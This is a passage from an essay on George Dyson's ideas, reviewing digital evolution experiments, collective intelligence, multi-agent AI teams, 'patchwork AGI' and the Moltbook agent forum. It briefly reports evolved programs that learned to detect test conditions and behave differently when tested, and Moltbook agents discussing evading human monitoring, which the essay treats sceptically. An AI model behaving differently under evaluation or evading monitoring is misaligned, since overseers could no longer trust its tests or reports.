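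These experiments mostly concern skills that people were still learning or practising. They suggest that people learn less when a machine does the work, but not that people lose what they already know. A trial by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, is consistent with this. It gave some of its 573 consultants ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks. They did better than the control group while they had ChatGPT, but showed no sign of knowing more without it.

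Evidence that experts lose established skills is scarcer. One study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the rate at which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Such a drop would be a serious loss, but the study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could also explain it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, which shows that the fear is common but not whether it is justified.

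Most of the experiments tested people soon after they lost access to the AI, so they cannot show whether the effects last or build up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effects could build up because people who get used to answers in seconds may find working alone slower and harder, which gives them another reason to ask the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it resembles Dyson's idea that people become dependent through rewards. The results from the guided tutor suggest that this kind of dependence is avoidable if schools, employers or users choose tools that leave some of the work to the user.

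## What later experiments in digital evolution found

Programmers wrote most of the changes in the commercial software that Dyson described, but artificial life researchers have tried letting programs evolve without them. They fill part of a computer's memory with self-copying programs or random code, and let it change through copying, errors and competition. Their experiments show that self-copying programs can arise without a designer, and that parasites and some forms of cooperation often follow. No experiment has yet shown programs becoming steadily more capable, let alone generally intelligent, without experimenters supplying goals or rewards.

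### Ray's Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, created a system called Tierra in 1990. Ray (1991) wrote in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that he would call a system living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. He wrote the first organism by hand instead of trying to reproduce the origin of life, and hoped that its descendants would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared.

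Tierra's organisms were programs that lived in a "soup" of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns. Ray compared processor time to energy and memory to living space. Tierra rewarded programs only for leaving copies of themselves. It introduced occasional copying errors and, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), killed off the oldest programs or those that generated the most errors.

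Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, since programs that evolved on real machines might become viruses that nobody could eradicate. He also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change breaks it, so he gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, with short patterns as labels instead of numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a pattern, and the processor searched outwards through memory for the nearest match.

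The ancestor Ray wrote had 80 instructions, but Ray (1995) notes that 48 of them did nothing except form these labels. This left evolution plenty to cut, and shorter programs, which took less time to copy, soon replaced the ancestor. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast, according to the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*.

Parasites appeared early. No program could write to another's block of memory, but any program could run the code there. A program that had lost its copying routine could search for the right label and use a neighbour's routine instead. These parasites had lost almost half their code, as Ray (1996) describes in *parasites*, and could multiply almost twice as fast as their hosts.

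Some hosts then became immune. Hyper-parasites also appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats exploited those groups. Ray had not planned these relationships and told *Messenger* that they surprised him, but he had made them possible by letting programs run one another's code.

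Tim Taylor writes in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) that the reproductive success of a program in Tierra comes down to how quickly it can copy itself. Programs evolved faster ways to copy themselves and new ways to exploit their neighbours, but nothing in Tierra favoured any other ability. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* argues that Tierra's organisms fail Ray's own definition of life, because their evolution is not really open-ended.

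### Tierra on a network

Dyson traced a line from Barricelli to Ray, who was still working on Tierra when Dyson's book came out. Mateosian reported in 1997 that Ray was building a global network for his organisms and intended to release them into it. Ray had proposed this "biodiversity reserve" in 1995. Volunteers would let Tierra use their computers' spare time, and the organisms would travel between machines to find it. He imagined them moving around the world each day to stay on the night side, where most computers were idle.

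Ray's plan for a Tierra reserve on the Internet offered a direct test of Dyson's idea that the Internet gives code more directions to move in. Ray and Joseph Hart later reported experiments with organisms that ran several processes at once and gave them different jobs. The project did not produce the explosion of new forms Ray had hoped for, or a lasting reserve. This is only weak evidence against Dyson's idea, because Tierra reached a tiny part of the network and its organisms had no contact with ordinary software.

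### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Avida's programs copy their own code, as Tierra's do, but researchers can also reward them with extra processor time for performing calculations. This lets researchers test how a complicated ability evolves.

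In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues began with a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but not calculate. One of the 26 instructions available to its descendants was NAND, which takes two strings of bits and gives a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. The researchers rewarded programs that performed any of nine logic functions, all of which can be built from NAND. The hardest was EQU, which gives a 1 wherever the two strings agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

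The easiest functions doubled a program's supply of processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied one another, a program that performed all nine functions got 2^25, or about 34 million, times the basic supply. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
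| EQU and the simpler functions, except one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

Programs could reach EQU without any particular simpler function, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. But programs never reached EQU when none of the simpler functions was rewarded. Selection had to preserve some useful parts before evolution could combine them.

In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step. The mutation just before it had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions.

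Nobody designed these programs, but the researchers chose which functions to reward and set larger rewards for harder ones. Once a program could perform all nine functions, no further calculation would bring it a reward.

Parasites can add some of this pressure. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) describes a later Avida experiment in which a parasite could infect a host only by performing a logic function that the host used to take in resources. The parasite then took part of the host's processor time. A host could escape by using different functions, and the paper reports that this contest favoured more complex ones. The researchers had still fixed the list of functions in advance.

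### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers each started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of them at Google, started with random bytes instead. They wanted to know whether replicators would arise if nothing rewarded them.

Their main language, BFF, extends a minimal language called Brainfuck. A program is a string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program contains 2.5 instructions on average. Four instructions move two markers, called heads, left or right along the string. Two add or subtract one from the byte under the first head, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Of the remaining values, zero can end a loop and the rest do nothing.

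The soup usually held 131,072 programs. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random and did the following with each pair:

1. It joined the two programs into a single string of 128 bytes.
2. It ran the string from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps. The instructions could change any byte in either program, including their own.
3. It cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup.

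The system never added or removed a program. A program could spread only by overwriting others.

One replicator from these runs consists mainly of a short loop that moves the second head one place to the left, copies the byte under the first head there, and moves the first head one place to the right. The second head starts at the beginning of the string, so its first move wraps it around to the far end. The loop therefore writes the first program backwards over the second. Because this program's instructions read the same in both directions, the backward copy works as well as the original.

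To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the whole soup. Random bytes hardly compress at all, while many copies of the same program compress a great deal. They made 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

| Starting soup | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with a fixed sequence of pairings | No | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
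| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The runs without mutation show that random changes were not necessary. The short runs show that replicators present by chance at the start can't explain most takeovers, since a replicator added at the start took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. The group concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

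The researchers followed individual bytes through one run. The first replicator appeared at about epoch 2,355, but it could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup. A new family of replicators later took over.

Replicators can arise without anyone designing them, but the researchers' choice of programming language mattered a great deal because it determined how short a replicator could be. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. Even in a variant where 25 bytes were enough, none arose in billions of executions.

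The group also ran 16-byte programs in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s, and replicators arose there too. At first several kinds coexisted, some in a sort of symbiosis. Then replicators that used the Z80's instructions for copying blocks of memory replaced them. Ray's warning that real machine code is brittle was therefore too broad, at least for very short programs. But the group had only anecdotal evidence that complexity grew after replicators appeared, and left open how much complexity could arise.

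### Whether merging drives complexity

Agüera y Arcas built a broader argument on these results in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which Ashford and colleagues cite as a fuller treatment of symbiosis in life and intelligence. He argued that symbiogenesis drives the growth of complexity, because simple replicators join into larger ones that can do more. This is close to Dyson's view. Experiments in the soup seemed to support the argument, since limiting how far programs could build on earlier combinations appeared to stop replicators from emerging.

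Agüera y Arcas then helped to test the claim and signed a paper that found against part of it. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that could recognise a single replicator before it spread. They compared interaction in the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Method | Programs tested for each replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
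| Random programs, with all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, with byte values as the soup wrote them shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, with about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

Interaction between programs in the soup worked better than plain chance, but generating random programs with a better mix of bytes worked better still, needing about one-fiftieth as many programs as the soup. Knierim and colleagues concluded that program interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search.

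This comparison slightly favours chance, because people chose the best mixes, while the soup had to arrive at a useful mix without such help. The researchers included the value 64 because it can set the two heads exactly one program apart, which makes copying easier. When they mutated programs gradually, at rates close to those in the soup, uniform random changes needed between 200 million and 950 million tests per replicator. Only the mix that included 64 beat the soup at every rate they tried.

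Knierim and colleagues also repeated the experiment that had seemed to show a need for mergers. They defined a merger as copying a run of bytes that no program had copied together before. When they cancelled interactions that produced complicated mergers, replicators still appeared but did not take over. This result supports symbiogenesis less than it may seem to, because a new replicator's first complete copy can itself count as a complicated merger, so cancelling those interactions may have stopped the replicator from multiplying.

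Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors still think that living things make powerful use of recombination. They withdrew only the idea that BFF is a good model of it. Earlier systems also offer little support for symbiogenesis. Ashford and colleagues note that Tierra, Avida and similar systems generally lack lasting unions that give rise to new kinds of organism. Parasites arise easily when programs can use one another's code, and temporary cooperation has appeared several times. Permanent mergers like those Dyson had in mind are much harder to find.

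### Adding tasks to the soup

Another team at Google, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), asked in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* whether replicators that arose from random code could also learn to solve problems. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. Each grid had its own polynomial, such as a quadratic or cubic, for programs to evaluate. A program that gave the right answer for three test numbers had up to a 100 per cent chance of interacting with another program in that epoch, and one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. The system did not copy successful programs, so they still had to copy themselves.

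Replication and problem-solving evolved together. The first common replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators that needed only a few bytes then replaced them, which left room for code that solved the tasks. The replacement also happened without rewards, but more slowly. When the researchers removed the Z80's most convenient copying instructions, another compact replicator evolved, but without rewards it had not finished taking over after ten million epochs.

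The researchers also made a successful program less likely to interact the longer it had run during the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently when tested. One part of the simulated processor always started at zero in an ordinary interaction but usually held a nonzero number during a test. These programs checked that part and stopped early if it wasn't zero.

Grids of programs needed contact with other grids to solve anything harder than linear polynomials. Programs did best when they took 5 per cent of their partners from the whole population, and too much mixing made the results worse. Even when the researchers devoted all 524,288 programs to a single task, the programs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Rewarding nearly correct answers did not help either. Programs did better when solutions to one problem could serve as starting points for another. For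 a similar reason, Barricelli had used exchanges between different worlds to keep his numbers evolving.

For comparison, the system also copied programs automatically instead of leaving them to copy themselves. The automatically copied programs solved more of the harder tasks, because they could use all their bytes for calculation and every copy was accurate. Programs that evolved the ability to copy themselves found a wider variety of routes to the same solutions, but were not more capable. The 32-byte limit also limited what programs could do, although with 64 grids some evaluated sixth-degree polynomials. Cicala and colleagues rewarded all these tasks, so their results do not show what would have evolved without a goal.

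### Language models that breed Core War programs

Core War is a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to make one another crash. Ray wrote in 1991 that such programs could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve, because random changes would ruin them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes.

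The model wrote or altered a warrior, and the system tested it in battle. A warrior scored points for surviving, and more points when fewer opponents remained. The system grouped warriors into many types by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and it kept the best warrior of each type. Performance fell when the system did not preserve variety in this way. At the end of each round, the winner joined the list of opponents that the next winner had to beat.

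Selection greatly improved on what the language model could do alone. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors on average. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs. For 96 per cent of the designs, at least one evolved warrior won or drew, but the warriors were specialists, and each won or drew against only 28 per cent of the designs on average.

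Warriors became more general when they had to face a growing list of earlier winners. One beat 80 per cent of the human-designed warriors. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors also came to behave more alike, though their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and slowed over time, and completing it would have taken an exponentially growing number of rounds.

The experiment shows that evolution need not depend on blind mutation. That resembles Dyson's account of software, in which programmers make informed changes and the world selects among them. But the warriors converged on one successful style, which is almost the opposite of continually producing new kinds of organism. They also relied on a program outside the game to copy them and to score them by a formula the researchers had written.

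Kumar and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models in a similar way to improve algorithms, scheduling and chip design. Such systems have produced useful discoveries, so evolution can improve capable programs, but it does this with a model that people trained and tests that people supplied.

### The problem of open-ended evolution

Researchers have struggled to agree on what would count as success. According to a definition quoted in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, an open-ended system keeps producing new forms instead of "grinding to a halt" at some best or stable state. But under this definition, even a slightly different parasite would count as a new form. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had found satisfactory criteria, although many systems clearly seemed to fall short. These systems produced a burst of interesting activity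 and then stopped changing in kind.

Size might explain some of these failures. Tierra's whole world took up much less memory than a single photo on a modern phone, and a 32-byte program has little room for anything complicated. But size cannot explain them fully, because Cicala and colleagues found that a large population with a single task did worse than the same number of programs divided among several tasks. Taylor and colleagues thought that digital worlds also needed better models of energy, matter and physical surroundings, so that organisms could change their environment and give their descendants new problems to solve.

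Ray expected natural selection to do better without goals, and wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative". His parasites support his view on variety, since no experimenter asked for them. The results so far suggest the opposite about ability. Programs evolved the ability to do logic or arithmetic when researchers rewarded it, and the harder functions appeared when researchers also provided useful steps along the way.

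The Avida researchers chose to reward functions that led by stages to the result they wanted to study, and they knew in advance what a correct answer was. The programs could still be said to have evolved, because rewards are part of an environment. Plants that capture more sunlight grow faster, for example, though nobody designed sunlight as a reward. But animals with brains evolved without anyone choosing which functions to reward, and experiments in digital evolution have not yet shown how to reproduce that.

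Dyson's network lies somewhere between Tierra and Avida. Its users reward programs for doing accounts, finding routes and thousands of other jobs, and no single person chooses all the jobs. This could supply far more intermediate steps than any experimenter has managed. If software became more capable there, however, much of the direction would come from what people wanted it to do.

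## Whether a network can be intelligent as a whole

A computer network might be intelligent as a whole even if people direct most of what its software does. Dyson thought so because he held that "all intelligence is collective". On this view, a single mind is a collective of neurons that understand nothing, and people and computers could form another collective. In a passage that Salon quotes, he wrote that they were already forming "a complex collective organism composed of individual intelligences". He drew support from Barricelli, who had made a similar argument about evolution.

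### Barricelli's argument about evolution

In 1963 Barricelli challenged the belief that evolution involves no intelligence. The argument for that belief is that natural selection consists of animals dying or failing to reproduce, neither of which requires intelligence. Barricelli replied that a neuron needs no intelligence to do its job either, yet examiners judge a person's intelligence by scoring test answers, without considering the neurons. He wrote that judging evolution differently might be the kind of misunderstanding that arises "before two alien forms of intelligence become aware of one another".

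This argument answers the objection that unintelligent parts cannot form an intelligent whole, but it doesn't prove that the whole is intelligent. Barricelli supplied the missing premise in a later review of his work. He said that intelligence tests measure the ability to solve problems, and that species solve them. He called the hereditary material of a species "a collective intelligence mechanism", because its rules for exchanging genes make the search for solutions much faster than blind trial and error. In this sense, bacteria that become resistant to a new antibiotic have solved a problem, although no single bacterium worked out the solution.

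Intelligence tests also have a time limit, and evolution is slow. Barricelli's own experiments with the board game Tac Tix gave evidence of this. According to Dyson, Barricelli estimated that his patterns of numbers might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours on the IBM 704, to play as well as a human novice does in the first few games. In 1963 the patterns briefly reached that standard on the Atlas computer in Manchester, but they got no better. Barricelli thought they were held back by limits on machine time and on the number of instructions they could use.

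Dyson defines intelligence as efficient search, which makes intelligence a matter of degree, so evolution could count as intelligent but slow. Critics can answer that a chess player rejects most bad moves without playing them, whereas natural selection can eliminate unfit animals only after they exist.

### From neurons to networks

Dyson applied the same reasoning to machines. He warned that it may be a "spectacular misunderstanding" to conclude that machines are not intelligent because individual machines fail to act intelligently. His inference runs roughly as follows:

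1. Neurons are not intelligent, but brains are.
2. A collection can therefore be intelligent even if its members are not.
3. The Internet is a huge collection of connected people and machines.
4. The Internet may therefore be intelligent, or become so.

Dyson's argument shows only that a network could be intelligent as a whole, because most collections of simple parts are not intelligent. A human liver has more cells than the brain has neurons, and its cells constantly exchange chemical signals, but the liver does not think. To show that the conclusion is likely, Dyson would have to identify what a brain has that a liver lacks, and show that the Internet has it too.

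One candidate is feedback that strengthens whatever works. Dyson came close to this idea when he compared the growth of a brain to the carving of a dugout canoe. He wrote that the brain starts with far too many neurons and prunes them until the remaining network "becomes a mind".

Ants show how such feedback can solve a problem. Suppose two routes lead to food, one twice as long as the other, and the ants leave a trail of scent as they walk. Ants that happen to take the short route make twice as many trips in an hour, so scent builds up faster there. Later ants prefer the stronger scent and strengthen it further, until nearly all use the short route, even though no ant has compared the two.

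*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites ants as evidence that the connections between a group's members matter more than the members' ability. For people, it cites a 2010 study by the psychologist Anita Woolley and others, in which a group's performance depended on how evenly its members took turns to speak and how well they read one another's feelings, and hardly at all on their average intelligence. In later experiments, other psychologists found that the members' own intelligence mattered more, so the evidence from people is less clear than the evidence from ants.

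The Internet has some feedback of this kind. When a search engine ranks pages by the links that lead to them, it combines the judgements of millions of people who never consulted one another. But most of the network's machinery gets no feedback on the quality of what it carries. Baran's routing tables, for example, recorded how quickly a message arrived but not whether it was true.

### What would count as evidence

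People who call a network intelligent may mean any of these things:

- It solves problems that its members cannot solve alone.
- It pursues aims of its own.
- It has a mind, in the sense that it has experiences.

Problem-solving is the easiest to test. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say that a group shows collective intelligence when its result beats the best that any member achieves alone and nobody has laid down a hierarchy or procedure for it. Even a majority vote can beat the best member, as von Neumann's calculation with unreliable machines showed, but it can't produce an answer that no member had.

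Wikipedia is a stronger example, because its editors build on one another's work and each knows only a small part of the result. Dyson is right in the sense that networks of people and machines can solve problems that their members cannot solve alone.

Collective intelligence can also be designed. Suber notes that Dyson's examples include networks of human calculators as well as free markets. In 1922, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who appears in Dyson's book, imagined a network of 64,000 people in a vast hall, each calculating the weather for a small part of the world, while a man in the middle kept them working at the same pace. No calculator would know the whole forecast, but Richardson had planned the entire procedure.

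An observer trying to show that a network has aims would look for a result that it keeps bringing about by different means when something gets in the way. Baran's network does this when it sends messages around a broken link, but delivering messages was the engineers' aim. For an aim to be the network's own, the wishes of its users and owners would have to be unable to explain it, much as List requires of a group agent. Nobody wants a traffic jam, but it would not qualify, because each driver's wish to get home explains it and the jam does nothing to preserve itself when the police open another lane. The growth of the Internet would not qualify either, because each person who connected a machine wanted it there.

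No accepted test could show that a network has experiences, and philosophers disagree even about imaginary cases. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China using radios to exchange signals as neurons do, and doubted that the nation would feel anything. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that anyone who thinks minds are wholly physical should conclude that the United States is probably conscious, because it processes information and responds to its surroundings in the ways such people consider relevant. Gray, in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, suggests that consciousness can be understood as emerging from matter. That would explain how a network could have a mind but not which networks have one, since things without minds, such as livers, are also made of matter.

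### How far Dyson goes

Dyson argues in his chapter that machines may be collectively intelligent, but he leaves sentience out. In the book he also left open what mind, if any, would emerge. John Brockman, the literary agent who founded Edge, attributed a stronger view to him in an introduction on the site, writing that Dyson "views the World Wide Web as a globally networked, electronic, sentient being", a claim Dyson does not make in the chapter.

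Dyson comes closer to saying that code has aims when he writes that self-reproducing numbers are gaining "increasingly detailed and far-reaching control" over conditions in the human world, and that this makes life more comfortable for the numbers. If he meant this literally, he would need evidence that the code controls something people do not want it to control. He may have meant it as shorthand for the effects of selection, as biologists do when they say that a flower wants to attract bees.

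Suber complained that Dyson's reflections on the thesis were vague. He called them "always brief, sometimes oracular" and found them only loosely connected to the history before them. They reminded him of claims in student papers that a colleague marks "important if true". But he conceded that his criticism might be unfair, because it might not yet be possible to argue for such a thesis in the detail philosophers expect.

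The concession is fair about minds, since there is still no test for them, but it goes too far about problem-solving. Psychologists had been comparing groups with their members for decades before 1997, so Dyson could have named a task on which he expected the network to beat its best member, or a result that would change his mind.

### How companies built AI

Dyson expected intelligence to come from code that spread and combined across the network. The strongest AI systems of 2026 came instead from planned training by a few companies. To build a language model, a company starts with billions of adjustable numbers set at random. Software gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of repetitions, the company trains the model further by rewarding answers that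 people approve or that pass automatic tests.

This is a kind of search, and to that extent it fits Dyson's definition of intelligence. But it does not depend on programs competing to leave copies, and engineers choose the goal, the data and the size of the model. Lu and colleagues observe that the main strategy in AI has been to make individual models larger and give them richer data. Cohen took Dyson's book to imply that AI researchers might as well look for signs of intelligence on the Net as try to develop it, but trying to develop it has worked much better so far.

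The models' training data supports Dyson's account more than the training process does. The models learned from text that an enormous number of people had put on the Internet for their own reasons, and no company planned that text or could have paid for all of it. A network that nobody designed as a whole therefore supplied most of the material for machine intelligence. Engineers also did not write the models' abilities one by one, and they often find out what a model can do only by testing it.

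Supplying knowledge is different from thinking. A doctor who learned medicine from a library has drawn on thousands of authors, but it is the doctor who makes the diagnosis. Similarly, a trained model is evidence that people on the Internet wrote a great deal worth learning, not that the Internet understood it. A defender of Dyson could reply that the model is a collective too, because it consists of billions of simple parts. That would preserve the claim that all intelligence is collective, but the collective in question would be one company's product, which doesn't show that the Internet is intelligent.

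The closest match to Dyson's prediction is the sharing of models that anyone may download. People retrain these models for their own purposes and sometimes average the weights of two models to make a third, a lasting combination of programs that once worked separately. But such hybrids are usually built from models that a company or laboratory trained at great expense, and they have not displaced the companies' strongest systems.

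### Teams of AI agents

Developers have also begun to connect models to one another. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, and several agents can work as a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in four arrangements:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without checking them.
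- In centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results.
- In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the task with one another.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let the agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for the best arrangement on each task.

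| Task | One agent | Best team | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | Centralised |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | Decentralised |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | Decentralised |
| Computer administration | 34% | 35% | Independent |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | Hybrid |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | Hybrid |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could search company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Minecraft planning does not divide this way, because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a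 separate agent, and the team used up its effort on messages.

Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse. Independent agents, which worked side by side without communicating, succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for single agents. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained less than half of the variation in new cases.

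Kim and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving teams and single agents the same total number of steps. The teams still processed 1.6 to 6.2 times as much text, so some of their gains may have come from extra computing. The models also date from 2025, and two of the tasks had only 20 test problems each. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a more recent paper on software teams, refers in its title to a classic book on why adding programmers can delay a project. It cites several studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed, partly because the agents repeated one another's work.

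The financial result shows that a group of AI agents can solve problems better than one of its members. The group does not meet Li and colleagues' stricter definition of collective intelligence, because the researchers decided how the agents would work together.

### General intelligence spread across many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose something much closer to Dyson's prediction. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this a "patchwork AGI". An agent that lacked a skill would pass the work to one that had it, or buy the skill in a market. The network might become generally capable gradually, or suddenly when someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks. They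 think this could happen even without a central coordinator, and that people might not notice at once.

Their main argument is economic. A business will not pay for the most powerful model if a cheaper specialist is good enough, so many specialised agents will come into use. Shared communication standards will then let these agents find and hire one another. To tell whether a patchwork AGI had emerged, the group would check whether networks of agents routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across enough fields. This test partly answers Suber's objection by specifying what to measure.

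The proposal concerns a future network, and the case for it has weakened in one respect. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The research group METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), put the figure for one Anthropic model at 16 hours or more. As single models can do more of the work themselves, combining them in a patchwork adds less. The economic argument still holds, since a specialist may be cheaper.

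Tomašev and colleagues accept that a network that includes people could still be a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the people did only narrow jobs for it, while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. Dyson's network would not meet this condition, because its users set most of the objectives. It could be very good at solving problems, but much of the intelligence would be human.

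### Moltbook

In late January 2026, a forum called Moltbook gave researchers a chance to see what happens when large numbers of AI agents simply meet. It works like Reddit, except that AI agents are supposed to write all the posts and comments. The agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to contribute. Gray repeats some of the stories that made Moltbook famous, in which the agents discussed how to evade human monitoring, considered forming a trade union and founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

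In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) studied Moltbook's first eight months. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but they found that only about 185,000 had posted or commented. They cite the security firm Wiz, which traced the registered agents to about 17,000 people. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week and then fell by more than 90 percent.

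In some respects the agents behaved like people on a forum. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post faded at about the same rate as on Twitter. But they voted differently. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it got only about six times as many. None of this behavior requires a collective mind to explain it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that many kinds of networks produce such uneven activity.

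People also partly controlled the agents' behaviour. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that preaches a religion may therefore be following instructions. A security flaw let people post directly under any agent's name.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by measuring the intervals between their posts. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on schedule should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post irregularly. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of its intervals by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li classified agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those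 with scores above 1 as influenced by humans.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent appeared autonomous, 54.8 per cent appeared to be under human influence, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral themes he traced, including Crustafarianism, claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent. The phrase "my human", which many agents used for their owners, came from the forum's instructions.

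Timing is weak evidence about any single agent, since an agent might post irregularly because little on the forum interested it. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as advertising language, did not match the timing scores. Ning Li relied instead on a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But he gives conflicting accounts of what followed, saying both that agents under human influence came back first and that autonomous agents did, because they needed no help from their owners. This makes his percentages uncertain, though the lack of any viral theme with a clearly autonomous source is still a good reason to doubt the headlines.

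Li and colleagues tested whether the forum was good at solving problems by posting tasks from accounts that looked like ordinary agents. Some posts contained very hard exam questions, some required agents to combine facts from several contributors, and some asked them only to continue a count. On the exam questions, the forum did far worse than a leading model working alone. Most posts received no reply, even when the task was counting. Agents that did respond could often combine the facts correctly, so the forum failed mainly because agents did not take part.

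Lu and colleagues reached a similar result by mapping who replied to whom. A few popular agents attracted comments from others, who then ignored one another. The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections holds such groups back, not the ability of the models. Their experiments with 22 language models do not fully support this. Their measure of how evenly agents took part hardly varied between models, but they had fixed who talked to whom, so it had little room to vary. The choice of model evidently affected whether agents adopted a proposed norm, since almost none did with one model and almost all did with another under the same conditions.

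Instructions may matter as much as connections. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the agents changed their behaviour overnight under strict new rules but mostly ignored gentle advice. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agent kept its influence for long and that the agents developed no lasting shared points of reference, so they had little to build on. Moltbook also gave them no common problem to solve. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) contrasts it with two incidents later that year in which agents faced a hard task together and achieved things none of them could have achieved alone.

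## Control when no single system or designer is responsible

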